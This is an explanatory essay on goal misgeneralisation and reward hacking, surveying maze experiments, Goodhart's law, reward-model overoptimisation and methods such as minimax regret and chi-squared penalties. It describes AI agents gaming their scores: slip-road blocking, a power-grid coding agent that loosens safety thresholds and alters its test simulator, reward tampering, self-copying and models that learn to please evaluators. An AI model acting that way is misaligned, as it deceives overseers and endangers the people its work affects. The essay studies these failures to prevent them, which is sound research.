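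That bias is hard to guess in advance. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had apparently learned to pursue the colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but their agents tended to follow shape more than colour.

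The obvious remedy is to remove the ambiguity. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the test levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, in which an agent went on learning in the test levels without any information about reward, and reports that the agent then pursued the right goal.

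### How rare the revealing levels can be

Keys and chests is a slightly different case because its training levels do not leave the goal fully ambiguous. An agent whose only goal was to collect keys would have no reason to open a chest. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". When keys are scarce, this mixture earns almost as much reward as the right goal, which can be enough for training to produce it.

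*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still earn close to the best possible average return if few training levels distinguish that goal from the right one. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and only one of 100 training levels distinguishes the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the other 99 levels and at most 1 on that one, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so it may produce this agent.

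They then rebuilt keys and chests as a simpler grid game. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the revealing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agent misgeneralised until about 10% of the levels were revealing ones. The threshold was also about 10% in a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner, and about 1% in one where the cheese usually lies on a dish. So the 2% that helped in CoinRun would not be enough in every game.

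Their remedy uses *regret*, the difference between what an agent earns on a level and what the best possible agent would earn there. A second program, the *adversary*, picks training levels on which the agent's regret is high. An agent that collects unneeded keys has low regret when chests are plentiful and high regret when they are scarce, so the adversary keeps supplying levels with few chests until the agent changes its behavior. Nobody has to know beforehand that keys are the problem. In theory, if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small amount of the lowest achievable, its return is within the same amount of the best possible on any mixture of the levels the adversary could have chosen.

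The remedy depends on measuring regret well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got good results in all three games when the adversary could edit levels and a separate program calculated the best possible return, even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. Designers usually can't calculate the best return, so the researchers also tried using the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. In keys and chests, the same adversary then did worse than ordinary training. With so few chests, the agent rarely earned a high return by luck, so its regret looked smaller than it was.

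### How a key comes to seem valuable

Langosco and colleagues used PPO, a method that trains two networks together. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* is a value function. After a move from state *s* to state *s*′, the method compares the critic's forecast with what happened:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the move and V is the critic's forecast. Roughly speaking, if δ is positive, the actor becomes more likely to make the same move again. (PPO actually combines several of these differences.)

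Picking up a key earns no reward, so r is 0. But when chests are plentiful, a key almost always lets the agent open another chest, and the critic learns to forecast this. Suppose each chest is worth 1 and the forecast rises from 2.0 to 2.9 when the agent picks up a key. Then δ is about 0.9, and training strengthens the move almost as much as if the key were a chest.

This estimate is good in the training levels. It should stop rising once the agent has enough keys, even if the level contains more. But the value function matches the reward only where training has corrected it, and the agent has never had the experience that would correct it here.

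Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it resembled the human brain, gives a more general account in *Reward function design*. An agent that makes plans uses its learned value function to judge them before carrying them out. The reward comes only afterwards, when it can improve the agent's judgement of later plans. That may be too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function.

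His example is people who avoid addictive drugs. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner whose built-in reward function favours things like eating when hungry. Addictive drugs would score very well on that function. But many people predict that they would become addicted, dislike the idea, and never try the drugs, because their learned values determine what they do. Some people who are already addicted change what their brains will reward by taking naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

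Byrnes asks the reader to imagine being a programmer who wrote a reward function and finds that the agent avoids what the function rewards, or even edits the function. The agent may be acting sensibly by its own standards, but the programmer can no longer predict what it will do by reading the reward function.

This account fits a planner better than the key collector. Langosco and colleagues' agents don't compare plans, and they use the critic only during training. In CoinRun, the actor and the critic learned different goals. The critic's forecast was highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no real difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor had been aiming for what the critic valued, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it walked straight through all 114 times. An agent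 can therefore learn the wrong goal even if its value function is correct.

### Subgoal stomp

Two decades before these experiments, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described how an AI ought to treat its subgoals, as distinct from its terminal goals, which it called *supergoals*. On this account, a subgoal is desirable only because the AI predicts that it will lead to something else, and it stops being desirable when the AI no longer predicts this.

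In Yudkowsky's example, achieving A is worth 14.81 and an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, so E is worth 83% of 14.81, or 12.29. If A's value later falls to 10.06, E's value drops to 8.35. The AI doesn't have to be retrained to care less about E, because E was only ever valuable for its chance of leading to A. Yudkowsky thought of subgoals as stored shortcuts, which an AI with enough computing power could do without.

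For an agent built like this, a key would be worth the value of a chest multiplied by the chance that the key lets the agent open another chest. On a level with 10 keys and 5 chests, that chance is zero once the agent has collected five keys, so it would leave the rest alone even the first time it saw such a level.

Yudkowsky used *subgoal stomp* for cases in which pursuing a subgoal damages the supergoal it was meant to serve. In his main example, somebody asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into computers to work on the proof, killing the person who wanted it. He saw two main ways for this to happen:

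- The AI may not look far enough ahead, or may not know enough, to see that its plan will harm the supergoal. Yudkowsky expected this to become rarer as AI became more intelligent, and thought that harmless mistakes in the laboratory would give plenty of warning.
- The designer may install a subgoal as the supergoal, as with the points for interviews. The AI then has no information about why anyone wanted the proof, or about what they wouldn't give up for it.

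A wiki entry, *Subgoal Stomp*, describes the first way differently. In its version, the designer installs the right supergoal, but a bug lets a subgoal replace it. It compares this to someone who wants money to live better but, after years of hard work, cares only about the money. This sounds more like the key collector than either case above, although the agent may never have had opening chests as a separate goal that could be replaced.

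Yudkowsky considered a mistake much like the key collector's, under the name *habituation*. In his example, a programmer asks an AI the time every evening between 6.22 and 6.53 for eight weeks, and then asks at 7.13. The AI replies "Six-thirteen PM", because the hour has always been six. Yudkowsky thought that his AI would see such habits as a threat to its supergoal and guard against them. For example, it could record why it adopted each shortcut and drop the shortcut when the reason no longer applied.

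He also rejected the idea that a subgoal such as curiosity could grow stronger with use until it took over. He argued that this worry came from imagining that an AI would work like a human brain. In his design, which he explicitly contrasted with neural networks, positive feedback could improve a useful shortcut but could not change a supergoal. His reassurance doesn't cover the agents that researchers went on to build, because they are neural networks and positive feedback shapes everything they learn.

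### Does a trained network keep means and ends apart?

The key collector's training did not require it to store the goal of opening chests in one place and derive the value of keys from that goal. A network that simply pursued both keys and chests would have earned about as much reward.

The agent's behaviour is some evidence, but not proof, that it had come to value keys independently of chests. An agent that valued only chests, and had learned from long experience that keys are scarce, would also begin a test level by collecting them. It would have the right goal but a false belief that keys were still scarce. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain what their agents did, and say it is enough for their purposes that a plausible wrong goal exists.

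Later work with a language model suggests the separation can be partial. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, to navigate text mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs. So it mostly treated the key as a means of reaching the goal, but 75% of the moves that took it off the shortest route were towards the useless key.

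Another maze had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

This isn't a direct repeat of the earlier experiment, because Arghal and colleagues didn't train the model on mazes. Its tendency to go for keys must come from some unknown part of its earlier training. Their instructions also explained what keys and doors do, which might lead anyone to pick up a key just in case. But even though the model could use keys and see the whole maze, a useless key affected its route.

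### Reward as a goal

Langosco and colleagues conclude that training an agent on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will learn to pursue that reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, went further in a 2022 essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that people are wrong to assume that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. In his view, reward shapes the agent by strengthening whatever processes in it led to the reward.

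The simplest learning rule in the family that includes PPO shows what he means:

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, α is the learning rate, and R is the return that followed action a in state s. The last term is the direction of adjustment that makes a more likely in s. R scales the adjustment, and its sign determines whether a becomes more or less likely. The rule doesn't require the network to represent R. After the agent has opened enough chests, the network has strong tendencies involving keys and chests, but it may have no concept of reward.

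The argument is weaker for other designs. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, has reward as its goal by definition. Some practical systems also learn to predict reward and search for plans that produce a lot of it. Turner later noted in the essay that it concerns methods like the one above, which do not plan with a model of the world.

Other researchers doubt that his conclusion will hold for more capable agents, even with those methods. Ajeya Cotra argued, also in 2022, that an agent that understands its own training could score highest by working out what its trainers will reward and doing that. Whenever they reward something by mistake, this agent scores higher than an honest one, and training strengthens the tendency that led to the higher score.

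Training might produce such an agent even if the trainers never make a mistake. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an AI that people reward for answering questions truthfully. Training has to leave out questions that are too hard for people to check. On all the others, telling the truth and saying what the evaluator will approve lead to the same answers. The paper proves that the AI may therefore learn to simulate the evaluator. Byrnes has a similar worry about punishment, because penalizing an AI for lying also penalizes it for getting caught.

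These arguments show that an agent could learn to pursue reward, or the approval of whoever gives it, but not that this is the most likely goal for it to learn. Turner can reply that "open chests" and "collect keys" also fit the training and are much simpler for a network to learn. The key collector gives him some support, because it gave up reward to get keys. But Cotra's argument is about agents that know they are being trained, and the key collector is a small network whose only input is a picture of a maze, so it has no way of knowing that.

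### Too much training or too little

If the key collector had kept learning on the test levels, it would probably have stopped wasting time on keys eventually. But Byrnes thinks more training can also make an agent worse. He describes learning as *sculpting*, because each reward brings the agent's motives closer to the reward function. This helps where the function is right, but the agent also learns to exploit any errors in it. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, an over-sculpted AI, whose motives fit the reward too closely, might kidnap people's families to make them approve. He also expects over-sculpting to lead to reward tampering.

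Designers could stop the sculpting early, while the agent still has the motives they want. People do something similar when they refuse to try a drug. They keep their current values, which would begin to shift toward the reward if they took the drug a few times.

But an agent that has stopped learning keeps its mistakes along with its good motives, and those mistakes depend on the path its training took. Brown and Young's experiments show how much the path can matter. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve learned to pursue one object, and the other 96 learned to pursue one and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

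The agents' preferences were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which of the two objects the agent would reach more often. Training did not require orderly preferences, since it only ever gave the agents one object to find at a time.

Agents also still valued the colour or shape of their first object after training on a second, even if the second object didn't share it. If the two objects did share a feature, the agents learned much less about the second object's new feature. For example, an agent that has learned to find red crosses and then trains on red diamonds can rely on the colour, so it has less reason to learn about the diamond shape. In such cases, swapping the order of the two training stages could change the final preferences considerably.

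The networks and mazes were small, but all the rewards were correct, and the agents still ended up with different preferences because they had learned the same things in a different order. A designer who stops training early would have to know which preferences the agent has picked up, and good performance on the latest task would not reveal them.

Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution. He thinks turning off all learning after a fixed time is too crude, and that blocking only certain kinds of update in certain situations might be better. Designers would still have to decide which lessons the agent should ignore.

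Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose the opposite remedy, which is to train the agent on the levels where it has the most left to learn from the reward. They state that this assumes the reward is reliable on those levels. It is reliable for keys and chests, but not for the tidying robot. If that robot had learned to leave the child's train set alone, its regret would be 3.6 (8.6 minus 5). The adversary would choose flats with train sets and keep the robot there until it learned to pack the trains away.

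## Optimising an imperfect score harder: gridworlds and reward models

More training only makes the tidying robot quicker at packing away the trains. But most scores designers use are partly right, so optimising them helps at first. How long it keeps helping depends largely on the kind of errors in the score.

### A goal plus an error

Suppose designers try many cleaning routines and keep the one with the highest score. The simplest assumption is that the score M equals the goal G plus a random error, where G measures how much better a routine is than the average one. Assume also that the error averages zero and is independent of G, and that G and the error both follow normal distributions (bell curves).

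To predict G from a score, split it into a multiple of the score and a remainder, G = bM + U, and choose b so that U has zero covariance with M. The error is independent of G, so the covariance of G and M is just var(G), and this has to equal b times var(M). The variance of M is var(G) + var(error), which gives b. With normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so U averages zero whatever the score is. This leaves

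E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(error))

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A routine that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, luck, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Designers should still pick the highest scorer, because a score of 6 predicts a value of 3, so selecting harder never lowers the expected value in this model.

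### Errors with heavy tails

That reassuring result depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* examines other kinds of error. In its simplest cases, an option's true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so any score far above 1 must be mostly error.

An option of value g reaches a score of m only if its error is at least m − g. Suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. The chance of a large enough error is then e^(−10(m − g)). Once m has passed 1, raising it further divides this chance by the same factor for every option. Good and bad options therefore drop out at the same rate, and the average value of those that remain stays at about 0.90. The paper calls this a weak Goodhart's law.

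With a power-law error, large errors are less rare. With the exponent from the paper's plots, an option's chance of passing is proportional to (m − g) to the power of −2.5. At a bar of 2, the best option needs an error of 1 and the worst needs an error of 2, so the best is 5.7 times as likely to pass. At a bar of 11, they need errors of 10 and 11, so the best is only 1.3 times as likely to pass.

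| Lowest score accepted | Average true value, exponential error | Average true value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The last column assumes that the smallest error is 0.01, which makes the average error less than 0.02. The power-law score is therefore much more accurate on average than the exponential one, but it leads to worse results under strong selection. This is the strong form of the law, because as the bar rises, the average value falls towards the 0.5 that the designers would get by choosing at random.

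The result reverses if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. If a few routines really are far better than the rest, an extremely high score probably belongs to one of them.

All of these cases assume that the error is independent of the goal. The paper proves that if the error depends on the goal, selection can make the goal's expected value fall without limit, even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. This happens if the error has the heaviest tails for the worst options. Job applications might work like this, since an applicant with no achievements has the most reason to invent some. Wang and colleagues give a reason to doubt independence in language models too. They argue that training pushes a model towards an evaluator's blind spots because high scores take less effort there.

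In a small simulation in the same paper, a program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The score used to choose the program underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate programs, the score and the user's true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the program with the highest score produced a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best program produced 56,539.

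Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply these results to general-purpose AI. They argue that developers cannot know in advance where optimisation will become harmful, because that depends on the tail of the difference between the score and the goal, and nobody can write the goal down. They consider the harmful case a plausible default and want developers to limit optimisation on principle, by stopping training early or restricting what a model can represent.

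The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, since a sample of ordinary outputs contains very few of the extreme ones that matter. The second part is weaker, because not knowing how heavy a tail is is not evidence that it is heavy, and the theorems cover only certain families of distributions.

### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often harm occurs in small artificial worlds where they knew the true reward. They used four kinds:

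- square grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with an exit in two of the corners
- grids with a cliff along the bottom edge, where an agent next to the cliff may slip off
- worlds of 2 to 512 states with random transitions between them
- branching trees, in which half of the end points stop the task and the other half lead back to the start.

In each world they drew two reward functions at random and used one as the true reward. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it.

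They varied the optimisation pressure by controlling how randomly the agent behaved. In one method, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the return the action can lead to under the proxy. If one action's Q is 1 higher than another's, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it when α is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when α is 0.1. The other method gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly and gradually reduces the bonus.

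In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. Small drops were more common than large ones. Drops tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and slightly larger when agents gave more weight to the future. The number of states made no significant difference.

These proxies were random blends, so the 19.3% figure does not estimate the risk with a real reward function. A proxy that a person designed may be closer to the true objective, or it may be wrong in exactly the places that a capable agent will find.

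### Why it rises first

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops with geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later times counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. Optimising a reward means moving as far as possible in its direction without leaving the solid.

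A simplified tidying robot can remove up to one bag of rubbish and pack away up to two boxes of toys, so its possible results form a rectangle. The score gives 1 point for each bag removed and 0.5 for each box packed away. The people in the flat gain 1 from each bag removed and lose 0.25 from each box packed away.

| Stage | Bags removed | Boxes packed | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
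| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rubbish runs out | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| Toys run out | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The score rises most steeply when the robot removes half a box of toys for every bag of rubbish. This also raises the true value, because the directions of steepest increase for the score and the true value are about 41° apart, and a step in one direction makes some progress in the other whenever the angle is below 90°. When the rubbish runs out, the robot reaches an edge of the rectangle. It can then raise the score only by moving along that edge, removing more toys, which lowers the true value.

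In larger problems, the path hits one face after another, and each time it turns, it may lead away from the true objective. Each turn also takes the path further from the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the agent gains less score per unit of distance. Later stretches are therefore more likely to lower the true reward.

This angle does not reflect differences between rewards that can't affect behaviour. For example, the angle is zero if two rewards differ only by a potential-based bonus, the kind that would have been safe for the circling bicycle.

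### When to stop, and what stopping costs

Designers can observe the falling rate of gain without knowing the true reward, and Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on it. If designers are confident that the angle between the score and the true objective is at most θ, they should stop training as soon as the gain in score per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times its value on an unobstructed path.

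The tidying robot gains √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, per unit of distance on its first stretch, and 0.5 along the edge. If θ is 41°, the limit is about 0.73, so the robot stops when the rubbish runs out, which is the best point on its path. If the designers could guarantee an angle of at most 20°, the limit would be about 0.38 and the robot would continue. Continuing would be right, because every objective within 20° of this score gives some credit for packing away toys.

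If the rate of gain only falls during training, this stopping point has the best worst-case result of any point on the path. In the experiments, the rule always prevented the drop.

But the rule stops the agent as soon as continuing would lower the score on any possible true objective within the angle, even if it would raise the score on most of them. Suppose the people in the flat are adults who gain 1 from every box of toys removed. The true angle is then only 18°, but designers who can't rule out 41° will stop the robot at a true value of 1.5, when it could have reached 3. In the experiments, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of world. The losses were largest in the cliff grids, while half the runs in the random worlds lost almost nothing. Only about a fifth of the cases had a drop in true reward to prevent, so Karwowski and colleagues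 recommend the rule mainly where avoiding such a drop is essential.

If the designers' estimate of θ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. They could estimate θ by having experts judge some of the agent's behaviour directly. In a more ambitious version of the method, the agent trains until the stopping rule applies, the designers use expert judgement to improve the reward, and training continues. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this process ends at the best policy if the successive rewards get ever closer to the true one.

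### Reward models: the curves of 2022

No one can list all the situations a language model might face, so researchers measure optimisation by how far the model has moved from its starting point. They usually measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which de Blanc used to compare an agent's old and new models of the world.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used this measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a true objective they could check at every stage, so they replaced human judges with a "gold-standard" reward model. They trained proxy reward models on this model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold-standard model's score.

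They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's faults lower it. Both values depend on the method and on the size of the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1).

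In an invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain in gold score peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25. Choosing the best of n answers produces a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 100,000 answers would raise the proxy score further, but the gain in gold score would fall to 1.14.

With reinforcement learning, it took a larger divergence than with best-of-n to improve the answers or to make them worse. Larger language models gave better answers and gained less from optimisation. But the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller models, and their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence.

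### How much data a proxy needs

Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and his colleagues had also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that optimisation could reach.

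This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is now the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

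Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The data term follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer. Developers should therefore let K grow in step with the logarithm of the amount of data, because beyond that point a larger K can't raise the limit.

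The formula explains why the gains level off, but not why they then turn into losses. The proofs assume that the proxy uses the data perfectly, whereas a trained reward model also has errors of its own.

In the experiments, √(log M) explained between 95% and 99% of the variation, though log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The experiments used best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers, so they did not test actual training. They did not test human preferences either.

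### Sudden drops

The true reward does not always follow smooth curves like these, so developers cannot always predict from weaker systems when a stronger one will start to go wrong. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on faulty rewards in several simulations, including traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment. They varied the agents' capability, for example by giving them larger networks or more training. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply at a particular level of capability, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

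*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes such behaviour in the traffic simulation. A few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The designers want short commutes but reward average speed. The self-driving cars learn to block the slip road, so traffic on the motorway flows freely and the cars on the slip road never get anywhere.

A less capable agent may only manage to smooth the traffic a little, which helps everyone. Blocking the slip road is a different kind of behaviour from smoothing, so researchers couldn't predict it from a graph of how well weaker agents did.

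This need not conflict with the finding that larger language models did not over-optimise more. That comparison was between models at similar distances from their starting points, while Pan and his colleagues' stronger agents could move further than the weak ones.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking using cases like the slip road. Their definition starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A score is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Average speed is a proxy because, when people drive normally, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. Reward hacking occurs if an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

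This excludes scores that were never reasonable, such as the negative of the true reward. It is also more practical than a standard that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022, which required a proxy to be impossible to hack. They found that only the true reward, possibly on a different scale, could meet this standard.

The definition is lenient because it does not count every fall in true value as reward hacking. The robot with the rubbish and the toys reaches a true value of 0.875, then falls to 0.5. If the base policy is to do nothing, the robot has still improved on it and so has not hacked its reward by this definition, although Karwowski and colleagues were counting this kind of rise and fall.

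In return, Laidlaw and colleagues can prove a lower limit on the true reward. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

The term χ² ("chi-squared") measures how much the agent's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. If an agent stays in situations where the base policy spent 10% of its time, χ² is at least 9. With a correlation of 0.9 and χ² equal to 9, an agent that raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations raises the true reward by at least 0.77 standard deviations. If the base policy spent only 1% of its time in those situations, χ² is at least 99, and at the same correlation the proxy must rise by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement in the true reward.

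Developers of language models already penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, which they measure by comparing the probabilities of its outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues show that comparing actions in this way isn't enough when small changes add up. In their diabetes simulation, the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. An agent can give slightly less insulin at each step. Each action looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise differences in the situations the agent reaches as well as in its actions.

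| True reward in each simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

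Every agent did worse than the base policy without a penalty and better with one, although the pandemic agent achieved little of the possible improvement. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because they come from the best of several penalty strengths, and finding the best one required the true reward. Still, the method worked fairly well over a range of strengths.

The missing entry in the table also matters for the earlier experiments. In the language-model test, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it because they found that a language model could hack it too. A rising gold score therefore does not guarantee that people would like the answers better.

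### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Designers can safely optimise a proxy without limit only if it ranks every policy the agent could adopt in the same order as the true objective. If they are selecting from a fixed set of options, and the proxy's error is independent of the true objective, it may be enough for the true objective to have a heavier tail than the error. Designers can rarely check either condition.

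Limited optimisation is more realistic, but the designers still need to know something about how good the proxy is. To use the stopping rule, they need an upper limit on the angle. To use the χ² penalty, they need an estimate of the correlation and a base policy they would be content to fall back on. They can get these numbers only by comparing the proxy with the true objective on a sample of behaviour, for instance by paying experts to judge it. A correlation measured on ordinary behaviour is useful because the penalty keeps the agent close to that behaviour, but it would be poor evidence about an agent without the penalty.

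Designers can also keep the expert judgements out of training, consult them at intervals, and return to an earlier version of the agent when the judgements start to worsen. They find the peak only after passing it, which is acceptable if the decline is gradual and they can undo the damage. A sudden drop leaves less time to react, so they need to check more often as the agent becomes more capable, in simulation where possible. If a single bad result would be irreversible, they can't find the limit by experiment, and Maier and colleagues' case for setting one in advance is strongest here.

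## Scoring outcomes only: the power-grid agent

Nobody would run a national power grid by letting an agent optimise until the first serious blackout and then going back a step. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a grid to argue that a fixed score becomes dangerous once the agent is capable enough. (The same three researchers wrote the earlier paper about rewarding means as ends.)

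In one example, a coding agent maintains the software that manages a utility company's grid. The company rewards it for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts something down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. These changes make both scores look good but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

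The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch any particular failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores only outcomes, and *deontological* if it scores the agent's actions directly, as when designers train an agent to imitate people. Scoring outcomes lets designers reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

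### Two kinds of ignorance

In the model, an outcome o can be a long record of everything observed, including requests, data and test logs. The designers' true reward r*(o) lies between −1 and 1. The designers supply a proxy, r̂. The agent learns the probability of every outcome under every policy and carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The *mutual information* between r* and r̂ is the amount of information, in bits, that the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r*. If the designers convey their wishes in a message of *k* bits, such as computer code or a set of human comparisons, the proxy can contain at most *k* bits of information about those wishes.

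Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines:

- The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designers' wishes. An untrained neural network is a typical example. On the grid, it would struggle to write a change that anyone accepted, and people would go on running things as they do now.
- The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best average true reward from a fully informed agent that optimises a reward function chosen without any such information.

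A humanoid robot whose policy is an untrained network just falls over. A superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world to produce whatever camera images that network happened to score highly. Neither robot has any information about what people want, but only the second is competent enough to do much harm.

In this model, a catastrophe is an average true reward below a safety threshold V†. The threshold can be anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀, where σ̄ is the true reward's standard deviation corresponding to V̄. The word "catastrophe" is therefore justified only if the gap between V̄ and V₀ is large. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be well above it. On the grid, V₀ is high partly because people review the agent's code; an untrained program that controlled the switches directly could do more damage.

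### Why a safe score needs so much information

The first theorem gives the least information that a proxy must carry if the agent's average true reward is to reach V†:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. For each outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could produce it if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. The *attainability* p is the highest of these chances.

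The theorem has three main conditions:

- Apart from what the designers' wishes themselves reveal, the proxy contains no information about the environment.
- What the agent can bring about is independent of what the designers want.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.

Marklund and colleagues consider a simpler case in which every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the agent can bring about one outcome in a million. The designers could send the agent a list of safe outcomes. If the designers and the agent share a numbered catalogue of outcomes in random order, each safe outcome is about 1,000 entries after the previous one, so giving its position takes about 10 bits.

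But the agent probably can't bring that outcome about. The designers don't know which outcomes are achievable, so they need to list about a million safe ones before they can expect one to be achievable. If none is, the agent chooses among unlisted outcomes, nearly all of which are unsafe.

In this case, the formula can use V̄ = 0.001 without the extra σ̄/2. The proxy needs at least 4 million bits for the agent to be safe half the time. With 40,000 bits, the agent could be safe at most about 1.5% of the time.

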